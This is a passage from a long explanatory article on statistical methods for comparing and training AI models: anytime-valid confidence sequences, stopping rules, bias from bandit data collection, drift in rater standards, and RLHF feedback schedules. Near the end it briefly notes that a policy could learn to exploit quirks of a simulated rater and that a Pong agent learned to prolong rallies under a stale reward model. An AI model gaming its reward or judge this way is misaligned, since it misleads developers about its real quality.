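The matching interval is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each observation. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval promises this only for one sample size chosen in advance. Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for the margin around an average after t observations:

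1.7 × √([ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / t)

It applies to outcomes whose chance variation is no wider than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For wins and losses, half the margin is enough. After 1,000 comparisons, with α = 0.05, the alternatives are:

| Interval for a win rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One look, normal approximation | 3.1 |
| One look, guaranteed for any sample size | 4.3 |
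| Confidence sequence, simple formula | 6.5 |
| Confidence sequence, tuned for 1,000 comparisons | 4.8 |

The interval in the second row is the closest match for the formula, because both avoid the normal approximation and assume only that chance variation is limited. The confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as that interval and 2.1 times as wide as the one in the first row, which most people would use.

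Howard and colleagues do not recommend the simple formula unless a user needs its simplicity. The last row uses another of their boundaries, under which the margin for a win rate is

√((v + ρ) × ln((v + ρ) / (α²ρ))) / t

with v = t/4. The number ρ determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest, and here it is 31. With that choice the margin stays below twice that of the ordinary interval from 100 comparisons to 10,000, but no choice of ρ makes it equally tight everywhere.

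### Ten rounds of win rates

Suppose people compare a new model with an old one, both fixed, and the developer checks the win rate after each of ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons. A single analysis of all 10,000 comparisons would have a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 51.6%. Checking after every round without correction would raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to 19.3%.

Under Pocock's rule, the developer declares a winner when the win rate is at least 2.56 standard errors from 50%. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires either model to have at least 209 more wins than losses, regardless of the round.

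With a spending function, the developer can skip rounds. If staff check only after rounds 3, 6 and 10, for reasons unrelated to the results, the thresholds are 3.93, 2.67 and 1.98 standard errors. Checking after every round would give thresholds close to O'Brien and Fleming's.

Under the betting rule, the developer keeps a score for each model, starting at 1. A win multiplies that model's score by 1.032 and a loss multiplies it by 0.968. These multipliers suit a true win rate of 51.6%. The developer declares the first model to reach 40 the winner. Each score has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance of one is at most 5%.

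The table shows the win rate that the new model needs:

| Round | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Spending, three checks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 54.0% | 60.4% | – | 56.6% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.4% |

If the new model has won 1,575 of 3,000 comparisons after round 3, a win rate of 52.5%, the developer would declare it better under Pocock's rule. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the developer would continue testing because the model's lead is only 150 wins. The spending function would also require more testing, as would the betting rule, since the model's betting score is only about 26. The developer has to choose one rule before seeing any results, because picking whichever rule gives the preferred answer would again raise the rate of false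 findings.

Pocock's rule needs about 1,270 comparisons per round to keep the 90% chance of detection, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs about 1,040. The betting rule has roughly a 74% chance of detecting the difference within ten rounds of 1,000, or 80% if the developer updates the score after every comparison and stops as soon as it reaches 40. It would need about fifteen rounds to reach a 90% chance. The developer can decide to add those extra rounds after seeing the first ten, which the other rules do not allow.

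All these figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If a few raters supply most of the labels, their habits make the labels correlated, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. Every rule in the table will then produce too many false findings unless the developer allows for the correlation. Stopping on a high result also tends to exaggerate the win rate, even when the winning model really is better.

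A developer may also want a separate verdict for each kind of prompt. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates how much more data this requires in an anytime-valid comparison of two AI systems. If the evaluator draws prompts in the proportions that users send them, one pooled confidence sequence is enough for the overall difference. If the evaluator instead maintains a separate sequence for each of ten equally common kinds of prompt and averages them, the overall interval in Hait's simplified case becomes at least √10 (about 3.2) times as wide, and reaching a verdict takes about ten times as many comparisons. Separate guarantees are therefore worth the extra comparisons only if somebody will use them, for instance to block a release that is worse on medical questions.

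### The dispute over lost power

Statisticians disagree about how much the betting rule must reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) compared it with an ordinary test of 100 observations, which had a 91% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A standard sequential test had a 79% chance when given the true effect size in advance, and 47% when it had to estimate the size from the data. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) found a similar gap in another example, 90% against 44%, and say that existing betting methods often need nearly twice the sample to reach the same chance of detection.

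Both pairs of authors think most of this loss is avoidable if the experiment has a planned maximum size. Koning and van Meer start with the ordinary test that the investigators would have run at the end. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test will reject, given the data so far and assuming there is no effect. This probability starts at the permitted error rate and, like the gambler's wealth, cannot grow on average if there is no effect. At the end it is 1 if the ordinary test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so no power is lost.

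In the ten-round example, the new model needs at least 5,098 wins in 10,000 comparisons to pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 2.5% level. After round 3 it has 75 more wins than half of the comparisons so far, so it must win at least 23 more than half of the remaining 7,000. If the two models are equal, the probability of that is about 0.29.

That figure falls short of a rejection, which requires a probability of 1, and in a test like this one the probability normally reaches 1 only with the last observation. So "free" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Koning and van Meer answer that an intermediate figure is still useful. A developer who ran out of money after round 3 could later test new comparisons at a 29% error rate instead of 2.5%, and the two stages together would still have at most a 2.5% chance of a false finding.

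Holmes and Walker turn the same probability into a rule for stopping early. The investigators reject the null hypothesis as soon as the probability passes a high threshold, such as 0.95. To offset the extra chances of a false alarm, they run the final test at a slightly lower error rate, by default 4.75% instead of 5%, and set the threshold by simulation. This typically lowers power by about half a percentage point, and a 2% larger maximum sample restores it. When an effect exists, the rule reduces the average sample by around 20% to 25%. Holmes and Walker also applied the rule to past data from a stroke trial with 19,397 participants, where it would have detected the benefit of aspirin after 7 months of a 15-month record. They chose a trial whose final result was already significant, so the example shows that the method can work on real data, but not how often it would stop a trial early.

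A five-look O'Brien-Fleming design offers almost the same trade-off, reducing the average sample size by 25% while raising the maximum by 3%. The new rule adds freedom over when to look, but it can still be hard to satisfy early on. With a threshold of 0.95, the new model in the ten-round example would need a win rate of about 53.1% after round 5 under this rule, compared with 52.1% under O'Brien and Fleming's.

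Comparing power at a fixed sample size also puts betting at a disadvantage, because a gambler can continue past that size. If an ordinary test narrowly fails at 10,000 comparisons, Koning and van Meer's probability drops to 0, leaving nothing to carry forward. With a betting score of 26, the developer still has a valid result and can keep multiplying the score as new comparisons arrive.

Some of the lost power also comes from the choice of bets. Most of the theory uses bets that make wealth grow fastest over a very long run, but trials are short. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) instead uses bets chosen for a trial of limited length, either to maximize power or to minimize the average sample size. It covers only single-arm trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as early cancer studies, but in that setting its designs are a practical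 alternative to the best existing ones.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that betting tests and the established tools for adaptive trials are formally equivalent. In practice, trialists usually design their tests to use the whole permitted error rate, while users of e-values accept some loss of power for more freedom to continue. A developer with a fixed maximum of 10,000 comparisons therefore has little reason to accept the 74% power of the simple betting rule. But a developer that expects to keep comparing the same two models for as long as users send requests has no final sample size to base the alternatives on.

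## Why do estimates go wrong when collection follows the data, and what does drift add?

The stopping rules in the last section use results to determine when a study ends. When results also determine which option people try next, the averages can be wrong even if the study runs to its planned end.

Take an option that succeeds half the time. Somebody tries it once, and tries it again only if it succeeds. Half the time the first try fails and the average stays at 0%. A quarter of the time both tries succeed, for an average of 100%, and a quarter of the time a success and then a failure give 50%. The expected average is

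½ × 0% + ¼ × 100% + ¼ × 50% = 37.5%

This is 12.5 points too low. A failure on the first try ends the repetition, while a success leads to a second try that may fail and lower the average. The individual results are sound, and repetitions average 0.75 successes in 1.5 tries, which is exactly half. The error comes from weighting each repetition's average equally, so that short, unlucky repetitions count as much as long ones.

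### How large the bias is

Bandit algorithms do the same thing less drastically. They neglect an option after a bad run, so its average stays low, and they return to it after a good run, when further results tend to pull the average back down. Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that the resulting bias is downward. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out its size for a family of common algorithms. They start from an identity that holds for any such method:

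bias = −Cov(n, average) / E(n)

Here n is the number of times the study uses the option, E(n) is its expected value, and the covariance measures how strongly n and the option's average rise and fall together. In the example above, the covariance is 0.1875 and E(n) is 1.5, which gives −0.125.

The best-known algorithm in the family, UCB1, always uses the option with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 ln t / n)

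where t is the number of observations so far. The second term is a bonus for options that the algorithm has tried less often. Suppose UCB1 collects 20,000 success-or-failure results on two options that both succeed half the time. The formula that Wang and colleagues derived for long studies puts each average about 0.06 percentage points too low, against a standard error of 0.5 points. If one option succeeds only 40% of the time, UCB1 uses it about 1,100 times and underestimates it by about 0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The better option's average then has almost no bias.

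These errors are small, but they shrink very slowly when options tie. A larger bonus reduces them, but within this family, halving the bias (measured in standard errors) quadruples the regret.

Bias in one direction matters most for one-sided tests, such as a check that a model meets a required standard. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three options are equally good, UCB1 collects 1,000 observations, and outcomes have a standard deviation of about 1. A test at the 5% level then wrongly concludes that an option's average is below its true value 6.8% of the time. With 10,000 observations, the rate is still 6.6%. For outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, the same formula gives about 5.9% at 1,000 observations. A test in the other direction wrongly concludes that the average is above its true value less than 5% of the time, so the two distortions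 nearly cancel in a two-sided test.

### When two options are equally good

An ordinary confidence interval also assumes that chance errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that this assumption fails under several common algorithms, including Thompson sampling, when no single option is best.

Suppose a study splits its first batch equally between A and B, then uses Thompson's rule, so that A's share of the second batch is p, the probability that A is better given the data. If A is better, p approaches 1 as the first batch grows, and A's share becomes predictable. If the options are equal, p never settles, however large the first batch is. Across repetitions, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the second batch will be split more unevenly than 90 to 10 in about one repetition out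 of five.

The chance results that determined the split also affect the final comparison. If B did badly by chance in the first batch, it receives few new observations, so most of that error remains in its average. The final gap between the averages therefore follows a mixture of distributions, one for each possible split, and this mixture is not normal. With two equal batches the effect is modest. Calculating the error rate from the mixture gives about 5.5% for a two-sided test that should have 5%. Zhang and colleagues simulated batches of 25 observations and found that the ordinary test produced too many false positives.

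Exact ties are rare, but ordinary intervals are also unreliable for near ties, where the gap is hard to distinguish from zero. However large the batches are, a small enough gap will cause this problem. Near ties are likely to be common when a developer compares successive versions of one model.

### Comparing within batches

The remedy from Zhang and colleagues is a batched version of least squares, the standard method for estimating averages and their differences. For two options it has three steps:

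1. Within each batch, subtract B's average from A's, ignoring every other batch.
2. Divide this difference by its standard error in that batch, σ√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations.
3. Add up the standardized differences from all M batches and divide by √M.

The analyst compares the total with the usual 1.96, or with a slightly higher threshold if the batches are small.

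The method works because the allocation is fixed once a batch begins, so each batch is an ordinary randomized trial. Chance results in earlier batches can change the split, and so the batch's precision, but the standardized difference has approximately the same normal distribution whatever the split. The batches therefore behave almost like independent studies.

Suppose raters pass or fail the responses of two fixed models. In the first batch each model supplies 500 responses, and raters pass 52% of A's and 48% of B's, a standardized difference of 1.27. In the second batch A supplies 800 and B supplies 200, with pass rates of 51% and 49%, which gives 0.51. The total is (1.27 + 0.51)/√2, or about 1.25, well below 1.96.

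Counting both batches equally in step 3 loses some statistical power, because the uneven batch contains less information about the gap. With these batch sizes and a constant real difference, pooling all the data would produce a standardized difference about 6% larger on average. The developer would need about 12% more observations to make up for the lost power.

In simulations where every option kept at least a 10% chance of selection, batched least squares controlled type I error more reliably than a leading weighted method when there were fewer than about 300 observations. With 500 or more observations, the weighted method also controlled type I error and had slightly more power. A bound that stays valid under any adaptive rule had much less power than either method. Batched least squares requires both options to appear in every batch, and the size of a batch must not depend on earlier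 results.

### Weighting by the chance of assignment

Inverse probability weighting removes the bias by using the probability with which each option was assigned, which the analyst of an adaptive study knows exactly. If B had a 20% chance of selection, each result on B stands in for five cases, so the analyst counts it five times. The estimate can be very noisy, since a few results may dominate it.

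A refinement starts from B's average in earlier batches and uses new results only to correct it. Suppose that average is 50% and B's chance of selection is now 20%. A case that receives A contributes 50% to the estimate for B. A case that receives B contributes

50% + (result − 50%) / 0.2

which is 300% for a success and −200% for a failure. These look absurd individually, but if B's true success rate is 60%, the expected contribution is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × (0.6 × 300% − 0.4 × 200%) = 60%. The earlier average was wrong and the estimate is still right.

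Contributions from a batch in which B was unlikely vary more, with variance roughly proportional to 1 divided by the probability of B. Multiplying them by the square root of that probability evens out the variance, which helps restore a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues used this version in their comparison.

Weighting cannot correct the estimate in the example that opened this section, because the option had no chance of a second try after a failure. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) note that weighting also fails for UCB algorithms, which make no random choices, and for designs that test for a while and then commit to the leader. They instead simulate the whole study many times under a hypothetical success rate for the option, using the real allocation rule, and reject that rate if the observed average is more extreme than nearly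 all the simulated ones. The simulation also needs success rates for the other options. Using their observed averages does not guarantee the intended error rate, so Cho and colleagues set these rates too high on purpose. On synthetic data and a political science survey experiment, their intervals were up to 50% narrower than those from existing methods, with the largest improvements for options that the design had not favored.

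The choice between batched and weighted tests depends partly on whether the outcome is discrete or continuous. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2026) compared nine tests, including weighted tests that calculate their thresholds from the true, non-normal distribution. The batched test could be more powerful for discrete outcomes, while tests with square-root weights had more power for continuous ones. Preference labels are discrete, which is a mild argument for comparing within batches.

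Weighting also requires an accurate record of the probabilities the study actually used, which can differ from those its designers intended. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, describe a sarcoma trial whose allocation depended on two facts about each patient. Staff entered these facts wrongly for many patients, which substantially changed the allocation probabilities in two of the four patient groups. The errors happened to favor the better treatment, which Thall and colleagues attribute to luck. A developer who chooses prompts adaptively should save the selection probability with every label, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

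### When adapting makes estimates more precise

Adaptive collection can also improve estimates, if the goal is precision and some options have more variable outcomes than others. The average of a variable outcome needs more observations to reach the same accuracy. For K options with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_K, the best allocation gives each option a share in proportion to its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With N observations, the squared errors of the K averages then add up to

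(σ₁ + … + σ_K)² / N

compared with K(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/N under equal allocation.

Nobody knows the standard deviations beforehand, so a study has to estimate them in a pilot. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, calculated how large an equally allocated pilot must be before a single change of allocation improves on equal allocation throughout, assuming normally distributed outcomes:

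| Standard deviations of the options | Largest possible reduction in squared error | Smallest pilot that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 43% | 12 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 18% | 80 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1.7% | 260 |

Adapting too early produces larger errors than not adapting. In simulations of the first row with 500 observations, a pilot of 8 more than doubled the squared error, a pilot of 12 reduced it by 12%, and a pilot of 28 reduced it by 32%. For the ten options in the second row, with 2,000 observations, a pilot of 50 raised the error by 11% and a pilot of 110 lowered it by 7%. With two observations per option, an estimated standard deviation can be tiny by chance. The study then almost stops sampling that option and gives very large weights to the few results it does collect.

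For a yes-or-no outcome with rate q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which changes little over the middle of the range. If four models have win rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% against a common opponent, even perfect Neyman allocation would reduce the squared error by less than 1% compared with an equal split. A developer who wants precise win rates therefore gains almost nothing by adapting. Adapting can help more with failure rates. In the earlier red-teaming example, a model failed on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of a rare kind. The best allocation for estimating both rates sends about 80% of the attempts to the rare kind and reduces the total squared error by about 27%.

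Lin and colleagues also studied a combined objective that counts both estimation error and regret. Under this objective, the number of observations for each inferior option in a study of N observations should grow as N^(2/3), much faster than the logarithmic growth that suffices when only regret matters. A simple way to do this is to explore at random with a probability of about t^(−1/3) at step t and use Thompson sampling the rest of the time. That probability is 10% at the 1,000th observation and 3.7% at the 20,000th. The mixture achieves the best possible growth rate, but in a simulation with eight options and 1,000 observations its combined loss was 1.78, no better than the 1.77 for equal allocation. A more elaborate rule that repeatedly solved for the best allocation had a loss of 1.45.

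### When conditions change during the study

So far the success rates have stayed the same from start to finish. If they drift, adaptive allocation can create a difference between identical treatments. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and after a lucky start for A the rule gives it to 80% of the second batch. Later patients are healthier, so 60% of them recover instead of 40%, whichever treatment they receive. Leaving chance variation aside, the results are:

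| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Second batch | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both batches | 680 of 1,300 (52.3%) | 320 of 700 (45.7%) |

A appears to be 6.6 points better. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test for statistical significance, but it exists only because A received a larger share of the healthier patients. If later patients were sicker, A would look worse by a similar amount. With equal allocation in both batches, the drift would affect both averages equally.

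Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, write that drift commonly occurs because the standard of care changes, for example as surgeons learn a new procedure, or because the patients change. In the lung cancer trial BATTLE-1, which recruited from 2006 to 2009, later patients were more likely to be smokers and to have already received the control treatment. Villar and colleagues simulated trials of 100 patients in groups of 10 or 20, with success rates rising by up to 24 percentage points. Equal randomization kept its intended error rate despite the trend, but adaptive rules could exceed theirs. They also cite Karrison and colleagues, who found that a rise of 12 points was enough to make type I error unacceptably high, especially under the most aggressive allocation rules.

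Thall and colleagues report false positive rates for trials of up to 200 patients that could stop after any patient. In the trials with drift, both success rates rose by 20 percentage points while the difference between them stayed constant. Drift raised the false positive rate from 18% to 36% under Thompson's rule at full strength, and from 24% to 32% with the exponent c = 1/2. The rates without drift were already far too high, partly because the data were checked after every patient.

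In those simulations, the frequent comparisons biased the estimated difference more than adaptive allocation did. A design that randomized equally but could stop after any patient had about as much bias as the adaptive designs. Equal randomization with only four analyses had about two thirds less bias, and drift hardly affected it. When the true difference was 10 points, its average error was 1.7 points without drift and 1.9 with it.

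Analysts have three main ways to correct for drift.

The most direct remedy is to compare within batches. In the table above, the difference is zero in each batch, so batched least squares would find no difference. Drift inside a batch does no harm either, because random assignment at a fixed rate gives both treatments the same mix of early and late patients. Karrison and colleagues found that analyzing each stage separately removed the inflation caused by a simple upward trend. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, batched least squares kept its error rate when both options' success rates drifted together, and it sometimes had much more power than methods that ignored the drift. When conditions are stable, however, comparing within batches loses power, as already described.

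A randomization test requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. The analyst keeps every patient's outcome and the order of arrival, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times, and counts how often the reruns produce a gap as large as the real one. If each patient would have had the same outcome under either treatment, the reruns show what gaps chance and drift can produce together. Aggressive allocation rules can reduce the test's power because their reruns often produce large gaps too, so the real gap has to be larger to stand out. The test also provides little information about the size of an effect, since it only tests the hypothesis that there is none.

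The remaining option is to include time in the statistical model, for example by letting the log-odds of success rise by the same amount at each stage. This uses the data efficiently if the trend has that shape. If success rates jump suddenly when one hospital joins, a straight line will miss the jump and some of the bias will remain.

These corrections are a reason to work in rounds, and regret calculations leave it out. A rule that updates after every observation never holds the allocation fixed long enough for a comparison within a batch. An analyst could divide the data into blocks of time afterward, but the allocation would still have followed the results within each block.

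### Raters whose standards change

In 2024 Shankar and colleagues described a pattern they called criteria drift among people grading language model outputs. People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them work out what they care about, so their criteria change as they go. The study involved nine practitioners, enough to show that the pattern occurs but not how strong it is among paid raters who work from written instructions.

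The effect of drift on an adaptive study depends on the kind of judgment. Suppose raters pass or fail single responses from two equally good models and become stricter, passing 70% in the first batch and 50% in the second. With the same split as before, the model favored by the rule ends with a pass rate of 57.7% and the other with 64.3%. The favored model looks clearly worse because a larger share of its responses was rated under the stricter standard. Comparing the models within each batch removes this problem.

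Preference labels offer some protection against drift, because one rater judges both responses at the same moment and any change in general strictness cancels out. They don't protect against a change in what raters value. If raters begin by rewarding detail and later come to prefer brevity, the win rate of a wordy model against a terse one will fall, because the difference between the models as raters judge it has changed. Each batch then gives a valid answer for its own period, but the combined figure includes judgments made under standards that raters no longer hold.

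A developer can measure such changes by mixing a fixed set of old comparisons into every round. The responses in this set never change, so a shift in its win rates beyond chance must come from the raters. Zhang and colleagues also show how to report a separate interval for each batch. To be 95% sure that all the intervals contain their true values, the analyst widens each one. With ten batches, each interval extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

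### The price of knowing the current difference

When the difference itself changes, a developer usually wants to know what it is now. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, calculated the least regret that a method must accept to keep such estimates up to date. For gradual drift, the cost on top of ordinary learning is proportional to

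(K / w²) × (1 + L / w)

leaving out constants and logarithms. K is the number of options, w is the full width of the confidence intervals, and L is the most that any option's success rate can change over the study. An interval of width w takes about 1/w² observations of each option. Drift makes those observations too old to rely on, so the study has to collect them about 1 + L/w times. Without drift, halving the width multiplies the cost by four. With heavy drift it multiplies the cost by nearly eight.

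Even if the same option is best throughout, the others still have to be tested to track their success rates as they drift. A method designed only to produce good outcomes would stop testing them, leaving their current success rates unknown. In preference labeling, continued testing would mainly require a developer to collect extra labels.

Sahu and Wells also provide an algorithm that achieves this rate. It divides the study into blocks. Each block begins by using every option equally often, which supplies the intervals for the next block, and then uses whatever seems to work best. At the scale of the labeling project, with 20,000 observations, two options and a total drift of at most 5 percentage points, the narrowest 95% interval that the algorithm's formulas allow is still plus or minus 20 points, and the equal sampling alone takes 9,232 observations, nearly half of the total.

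If drift within a block is small compared with chance error, the analyst can get much narrower intervals by applying an ordinary interval to all the data from the latest block, including results collected while pursuing good outcomes. In the example, the equal sampling in one block would by itself give about plus or minus 4 points, with 1,154 observations per option. In simulations by Sahu and Wells, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should when drift was negligible, but less often than they should when it was not.

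They also ran simulations based on click rates for five articles on Yahoo's front page, where the best article changed 11 times in 90,000 rounds. Spending more rounds on estimation made estimates of the current differences more accurate but reduced clicks. A version that stopped sampling an article once its interval was narrow enough balanced accuracy and clicks better than a version with a fixed quota.

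This saving depends on knowing a limit on how fast conditions can change. Sahu and Wells proved that a method with low regret cannot, in general, learn that limit from its own data and safely narrow its intervals when results look stable. Such a method seldom samples the options that seem worse, so one of them could improve for a while without the change appearing in the data.

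## What happens when language models get human feedback once, in rounds or continuously?

A developer who trains a language model on human feedback deliberately changes the responses that raters see next with every update, whereas the drift in the earlier examples was unintended. Several experiments have tested how much a developer loses by collecting every label at the start and gains by updating the model more often.

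### Feedback gathered in advance

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and a reward model learned from their choices while the program practiced. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

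Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the beginning, with an automatic judge that used the true score in place of people. The results were poor. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The program's behavior changed during training, but the reward model was trained only on clips from the beginning, so it captured only part of what determined the true score.

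The normal schedule spread the comparisons over training but put more of them early. The rate of new comparisons fell in inverse proportion to training time, so each doubling of training time added roughly the same number.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran a similar test on GPT-2, an early language model, with human raters. For simple changes of style, such as continuing a story more cheerfully, the timing of feedback made no visible difference. Raters split 50–50 between a model trained on 5,000 labels gathered in advance and one trained on 5,000 gathered during training.

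On summaries, by contrast, with 60,000 labels each, the model trained on labels gathered during training won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the results table, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Each figure rests on 1,024 texts, so the choice of texts adds a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs are a larger concern. On Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although extra labels should not make a model worse. Gathering labels during training therefore plausibly helps, but how much is uncertain.

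### Why developers settled on rounds

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against continuous collection after trying it. Their system refitted the reward model 19 times during training and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labeling company. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and they often had to switch back to labels gathered in advance to find it. By the time the company identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model.

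A larger problem also went undetected. The summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed this partly because continuous collection made quality harder to control.

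They recommended collecting feedback in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. A batch can take longer to come back, which leaves time to check it. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also supports gathering many labels between updates, because updating a large model is expensive.

Anthropic was working in roughly weekly rounds by 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method "online", but they trained new models each round instead of adjusting the old ones. They tested two training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of responses from the initial models. The other used equal parts of comparisons of responses from the initial models, responses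 an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the regularly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence that fresh comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones. It does not show that weekly updates are better than monthly ones. Some of the gain may also come from picking the best of several responses, which requires no policy update.

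Later rounds were also harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of people's choices between the initial models' responses, but only 67% for the updated models, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Training also tends to make a model's responses more alike, so Bai and colleagues had several versions of the model write responses at once.

Meta collected human comparisons of responses weekly for its Llama 2 chat models and trained five successive versions. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Meta kept collecting them so that the reward model would stay current as the chat model changed.

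Rounds created a new problem, however. Meta trained the third version only on the best responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem. They also had both the new and previous versions write responses for the next round of labeling, so the same labels could be used to compare the versions. Since both faced the same raters in the same period, drift could not favor either.

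Specialists can also give feedback in rounds. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) had practicing architects rank four floor plans at a time and correct the best one, and updated the model between rounds. They collected 90,000 pairwise preferences, which required at least 15,000 rankings because a ranking of four plans contains at most six pairs. Human evaluators chose the finished system as the best model 89.3% of the time, but the study had no single-round version to compare it with.

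### Google DeepMind's four schedules

Google DeepMind's March 2026 experiment compared the offline, periodic and online schedules described earlier with a fourth, which also picked the most informative pairs of responses to send to the rater. Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. The simulated rater, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave each response a reward and then chose between the two at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

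| Schedule | New policy after | Policies over 200,000 choices | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All choices | 1 | Random |
| Periodic | 25,600 choices | About 8 | Random |
| Online | 64 choices | About 3,100 | Random |
| Online with guided queries | 64 choices | About 3,100 | The most informative of many |

The measure of success was the win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Online training with guided queries did best, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched offline training on 200,000.

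This saving of more than tenfold does not measure the effect of update frequency alone. At 20,000 choices, the periodic schedule had not yet made its first update, while the online schedules had made about 310. A periodic schedule with a small first round might have captured part of the early gain, much as small first batches help in bandit problems.

The online schedules also trained the policy more intensively. For each prompt, the offline version used one random pair of responses, in both orders. The online versions generated sixteen responses and also used, as a pair, the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. After each batch of 64 choices, they trained similarly on 64 more prompts with no rater input.

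The results are less certain to hold for human feedback because the choices came from a simulator. It answered immediately, its standards never drifted, and it followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumed. It also judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve. The delay in the earlier labeling project was 5,000 comparisons, a quarter of the number within which the tenfold saving appeared.

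### Why online training used to collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by returning to an earlier version of the policy or by taking smaller training steps, but both gave worse results than their eventual solution.

The solution changes the signal that strengthens or weakens a response. If the reward model gives a response probability p of beating its rival, the ordinary signal is

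p − ½

When p = 0.8, training strengthens the response with a signal of +0.3 and weakens its rival with a signal of −0.3. The new method adds a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to both signals. A nudge of 0.05 would make them +0.35 and −0.25.

Asghari and colleagues show by experiment that the nudge, a constant added to every signal, helps. Weakening one response shifts probability to everything else the model could write, including nonsense, and the nudge probably limits this shift. The constant would cancel out on average if the responses were random draws from the full policy. But when writing responses for the rater, the model picked each token from its five most probable options. With this sampling, the nudge raises the total probability of those five tokens, which keeps probability from moving to unlikely text.

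The method also penalizes movement away from an anchor, a running average of the policy's recent versions. Because the anchor moves, the penalty mainly prevents sudden changes. A fixed anchor would increasingly hold the policy back over thousands of updates.

Online training also needs a way to update the reward model without much computation. Refitting it to all the labels so far after every 64 new ones would mean processing about 313 million labels by the end, counting repeats. The periodic schedule requires processing about 0.9 million, and a single fit requires 200,000. Asghari and colleagues therefore adjusted the existing reward model after each batch.

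Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* that such a shortcut need not make learning less efficient. Their method, in which the learner chooses its own queries, takes computing time proportional to T for T labels and doesn't have to store old labels. An earlier method with a similar guarantee took time proportional to T² log T. The proof covers reward models in which only the last layer learns, so it does not directly apply to the Gemma experiment, where the whole reward model changed.

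### How much comes from better queries?

The guided version differs from the plain online version mainly in how it picks pairs. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the probability that one response will beat another. For every prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. The rater receives the pair on which the networks' estimates vary most.

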